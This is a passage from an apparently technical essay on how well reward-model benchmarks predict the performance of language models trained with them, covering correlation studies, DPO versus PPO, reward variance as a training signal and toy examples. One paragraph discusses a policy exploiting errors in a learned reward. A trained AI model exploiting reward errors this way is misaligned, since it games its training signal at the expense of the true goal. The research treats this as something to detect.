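Nine reward models is a small sample, however. The standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 with nine data points runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures in many domains against the same nine ratings, and the highest of many correlations tends to overstate the true relationship. The negative result for RewardBench is also weak evidence, because they had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and the small differences in score made any correlation hard to detect.

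Frick and colleagues scored each reward model separately on categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories generally predicted the ratings better than its average or best scores did, and for accuracy the correlation reached 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weak domain during training. This gives some support for worst-case measures, although the worst of a few category averages is still very different from the largest error on any response.

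Their other data include a counterexample. The reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred a correct program to an incorrect one only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance, yet the copy trained with it had the third-highest rating of the nine. Voters on Chatbot Arena ask about many things besides code, so a fault in one domain need not affect the overall rating much.

DPO is also a mild test, because the reward model only scores responses that the Llama model had already written, not the unfamiliar ones that PPO may lead to. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may place different demands on a reward model. In their best-of-32 tests, many reward models picked worse programs as the number of samples grew.

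The table collects the correlations for language models.

| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Measure | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Best-of-n | Accuracy on RewardBench | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | PPO | Accuracy on RewardBench | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Accuracy on human preferences | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 score | 0.87 |

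The numbers aren't directly comparable because the studies measure performance differently. The first two rows use the score from another reward model, the third uses human votes, and the last uses test results.

### Wrong rewards and rewards that are hard to optimise

A low correlation, like a failed rollout test, may be due to the reward or the optimiser. The reward may be wrong outside the test data, as Mirage is behind the wall, or it may be right but hard to optimise.

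In one case reported by Malik and colleagues, it isn't clear which of the two happened. Several reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the language model under PPO. They had started from a different base model than the language model being trained. Performance also dropped, though less, when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Reducing the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap.

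Benchmark scores still predicted best-of-16 results, which used responses from the same language model that PPO started from. The reward models could therefore judge that model's ordinary responses. The problem must arise later in training, either because the reward models misjudge the new responses that PPO produces or because their scores are a poor training signal.

Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), which shows that a reward model's usefulness for training depends on both its accuracy and how much its scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

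The reason is easy to see for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the basic version, the update for one prompt follows the gradient of the expected score. Subtracting the average score m from every response leaves the gradient unchanged:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\hat R(y) - m)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\|\nabla J\| \;\le\; \text{sd}(\hat R)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\|\nabla\log\pi(y)\|^2}$$

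where sd(R̂) is the standard deviation of the scores under the current policy. If the policy's responses all get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero and training barely moves, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. One reward model gives correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, and another gives them 0.01 and 0. Both have an accuracy of 100% and a STARC distance of zero from the true reward. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the best policy for the first reward model is almost always correct, but the best policy for the second is correct only 23% of the time because the penalty outweighs the small reward.

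An engineer could fix this by multiplying the second reward by 100. But one multiplier can't fix a reward model that separates the answers clearly on some prompts and barely on others. It also doesn't help when the policy almost never gives a correct answer. If only one response in a million is correct, even a perfect reward gives nearly all responses the same score.

Tracking the learned reward during training helps to tell the two failures apart, though both can happen in the same run. If the learned reward rises while true performance stays flat or falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the learned reward. If the learned reward hardly rises, the optimiser is making little progress, and the result is weak evidence about whether the learned reward is right.

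Another check is to run the same optimiser on the true reward. Wen and colleagues include this in their score, which divides the improvement from optimising the reward model by the improvement from optimising the true reward. A weak optimiser lowers both improvements, so the ratio removes most of the optimiser's influence if it handles both rewards about equally well, which is plausible for ten reward models of the same kind.

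Training on the true reward doesn't always produce the highest true return. In the PointMaze with the moved wall, policies trained on the true reward earned a true return of −6.59, while policies trained on the preference reward earned −5.04, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. No policy can have a higher true return than the optimal one, so the optimiser must have failed to find an optimal policy when trained on the true reward. The preference reward was apparently easier for it to learn from. Ranking the two rewards by these returns would put the preference reward ahead of the true one.
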